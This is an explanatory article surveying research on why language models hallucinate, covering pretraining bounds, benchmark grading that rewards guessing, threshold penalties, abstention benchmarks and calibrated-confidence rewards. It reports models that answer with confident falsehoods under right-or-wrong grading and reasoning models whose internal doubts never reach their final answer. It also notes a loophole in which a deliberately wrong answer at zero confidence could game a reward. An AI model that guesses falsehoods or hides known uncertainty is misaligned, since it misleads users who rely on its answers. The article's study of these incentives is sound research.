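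Better evidence comes from inside the networks. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each part of a model and found that typically about 5% of the parts determined the margin. Parts in earlier layers mostly shifted the margin towards answering, and parts in later layers counteracted this too weakly. Amplifying the later parts, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. But a small classifier trained on the activations of all these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin, so some of the information is lost before the output. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in models trained to reason at length, which register that a problem is unsolvable but do not indicate this in their output.

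### Why pretraining produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both claims and adds experiments.

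The first part compares writing text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid.

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let |V| and |E| be their sizes.
2. Build a test in which half the examples come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Use the language model as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

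If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on this "is it valid?" test, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of training text and the share of generated text that lies above the threshold. It measures miscalibration in the model's distribution over texts, not in the confidence the model expresses.

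The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error above the threshold. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability more than 1/|E|, over twice that share. The second is rejecting a valid text at or below the threshold. If these texts make up a share m of the training text, they make up m/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about m to everything at or below the threshold. Valid texts there receive at most |V|/|E| in total, because each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

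Suppose the only task is to state the birthday of someone who does not appear in the training data. There are 365 possible dates, of which 364 are wrong. With no information about the person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and gets half of its test examples wrong. The inequality then implies that at least 99.7% of the generated dates must be wrong. The actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.7%.

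A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model's output looks nothing like its training text, so its δ is close to 1. Pretraining discourages this because, if δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a single factor would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same kind of argument for confidence in answers. Post-training can make the model's output stop matching the training text, and Kalai and colleagues think it should. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a finished product must hallucinate.

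### Facts that appear once

The bound becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked the rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The link comes from Alan Turing's estimate that, when items are drawn at random, the chance that the next one will be new is roughly the share of draws so far that produced an item seen only once. Suppose a collection has ten mentions of birthdays, five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so about 20% of further mentions should concern somebody not yet in the collection. A model that gives birthdays for these missing people will nearly always be wrong.

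The newer theorem also covers prompts and training data that contain "I don't know". It states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of singletons, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The usual summary, that 20% singletons imply at least 20% hallucinations, holds only for very large N. With a million examples and no miscalibration, the guaranteed rate is about 8%, and with ten thousand the bound says nothing.

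The theorem also does not explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear many times in web text, so few are singletons. Kalai and colleagues instead suggest that the networks store such lists poorly. Kalai and Vempala had also concluded that these errors are not statistically inevitable, so other designs might avoid them.

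### Grading that rewards guessing

The second part of the explanation is grading that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Some guess then always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

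The announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Comparison | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
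| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Repeat, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Repeat, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Repeat, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate in the first two comparisons, although it gave about three times as many wrong answers. The last two rows show how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When instructed to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

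### The threshold rule

A penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for blind guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

p − (1 − p) · L > 0.

A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile exactly when p exceeds a chosen threshold t. The condition then becomes p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3.

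| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

This is Chow's rule for classifiers, with the penalty for abstaining set to 1 − t. An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake.

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, a penalty of about 0.04 per wrong answer would have put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −0.56 per question and o4-mini −2.01, both worse than the 0 scored by a program that never answered. Neither model had been told about a penalty, so this is an unfair test of their judgement.

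### Putting the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring in the question itself. A model can then guess when the scoring allows it and hold back when errors are heavily penalized. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this approach, since developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

In February 2026 they tested the idea on four models with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, to see which kind of scoring would give a developer a reason to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell gives the score without and then with the safeguard. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

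| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers accuracy for every model but raises every net score. The middle column shows that the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive, whether or not the question mentions it. Stating the rule also raised the net score of all four models, even without the safeguard.

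Kalai and colleagues also report that under open rubrics the safeguard helped when there was no penalty. Because abstaining is pointless without a penalty, they used a different procedure for this case and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The result shows that a second attempt can raise accuracy, but not that checking for consistency and abstaining does.

Incentives explain only part of the models' behavior in this experiment. In all but one case, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, so they responded to the rule. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question included the penalty for a mistake. Either their confidence was too high or they did not act on it. A scoring rule can reward honest abstention, but a model also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right to decide when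 to abstain.

Real users rarely say how sure an answer must be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions are closer to real use. So a model that does well with an explicit threshold may still misjudge the stakes when a patient asks about a dose. Dividing responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out useful hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912". The claim that leaderboards make hallucination persist depends on how companies choose models, which the experiment did not observe.

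### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

Unlike SimpleQA questions, which have answers that a model may not know, some questions have no definite answer, at least as asked. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark covers six situations: unknown answers, false premises, information that may be out of date, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent.

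Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science problems by taking existing ones and deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a shopkeeper's stock might be reduced to "How many are left?" They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by refusing every question, but the models tested rarely abstained when they should have answered.

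Across 20 models, abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly absent on another, and larger models were hardly better. Two models given reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training, and often made up the missing information. Longer reasoning generally raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues later found something similar, a signal that did not reach the output.

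This is some of the best evidence for the incentive explanation. Both models in each pair were built from the same original model, so differences in pretraining cannot account for the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of the Tülu models released after each stage of post-training. Imitating good answers and learning from preferences improved abstention in most situations, though not when context was missing. The final stage, which rewarded only verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. However, the paired comparison includes only two reasoning models from early 2025, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more needless refusals, so instructions can reverse part of the drop.

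### Scores in late 2026

Some tests now penalise wrong answers by default. Kalai and colleagues cite the net score in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also uses a net score, ranging from −100 to 100, for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

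Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so models have probably improved more since 2025 than these scores show.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's two figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It apparently knew fewer answers than Fable 5.1 but was much better at declining to answer when it did not know.

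The net score hides much of this difference because it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 3, the same responses would give Carbon a score of about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. The hallucination rate is also inadequate on its own, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Argon had the lowest rate but was not in the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

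### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on correctness, stated confidence has no effect on it. Suppose instead that the model gives an answer along with a confidence q, and receives

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average for stating 60%, and 0.20 for stating 100%.

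The reward needs the first term, c, because a model could reduce the second term, the Brier penalty, to zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p², so an answer more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would receive 0.

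This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiplying the threshold scores by 1 − t makes a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t. If the model answers whenever q exceeds t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half of c − (q − c)². Rewarding calibrated confidence therefore trains a model for every threshold, rather than only the one set by a fixed penalty.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested the threshold version on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. They stated the threshold in each question, trained the model on trivia questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They compared four variants of the training, with three runs each, and found no consistent gain from the changes. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence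 about what a large developer could achieve. They note that gains were reported, with other data and settings, for an earlier method, TruthRL, which rewards right answers, abstentions and errors differently.

Their second approach left the answering model alone and trained a separate selector to judge its answers.

1. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, which gave 8,000 examples marked right or wrong.
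2. A copy of the model with a small set of extra weights learned to predict these marks from the question and the answer.
3. A simple formula, fitted on 500 other questions, turned the selector's scores into calibrated probabilities.
4. The system showed an answer only if its probability exceeded the stated threshold.

The baseline was a filter based on the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions. On new trivia questions, the selector raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that means about 26 right answers instead of 16, with no increase in wrong ones.

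### Whether the gains carry over

Terven and colleagues then applied the same selector, with its calibration unchanged, to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It still beat the P(True) filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains. At a given threshold t, this happens only when the share of correct answers among those shown is below t, so the selector's probabilities were too high. Image classifiers showed the same pattern in the 2019 comparison, where a correction fitted on familiar data left networks overconfident on shifted data. The grading may explain some of the shortfall, because it accepted only answers that matched a reference list and could reject a correct answer that was worded differently.

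The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on internal activations did better on new material, improving decisions on benchmarks absent from its training. The approach also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion weights. The two results are compatible if unanswerable questions share features a classifier can learn, such as a missing detail or a future event. A fact the model does not know may not look different from one it does know.

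According to Terven and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues found that a program for predicting a model's errors worked better when given some examples from outside its main subject area. Adding textures to the held-out photographs similarly helped image classifiers.
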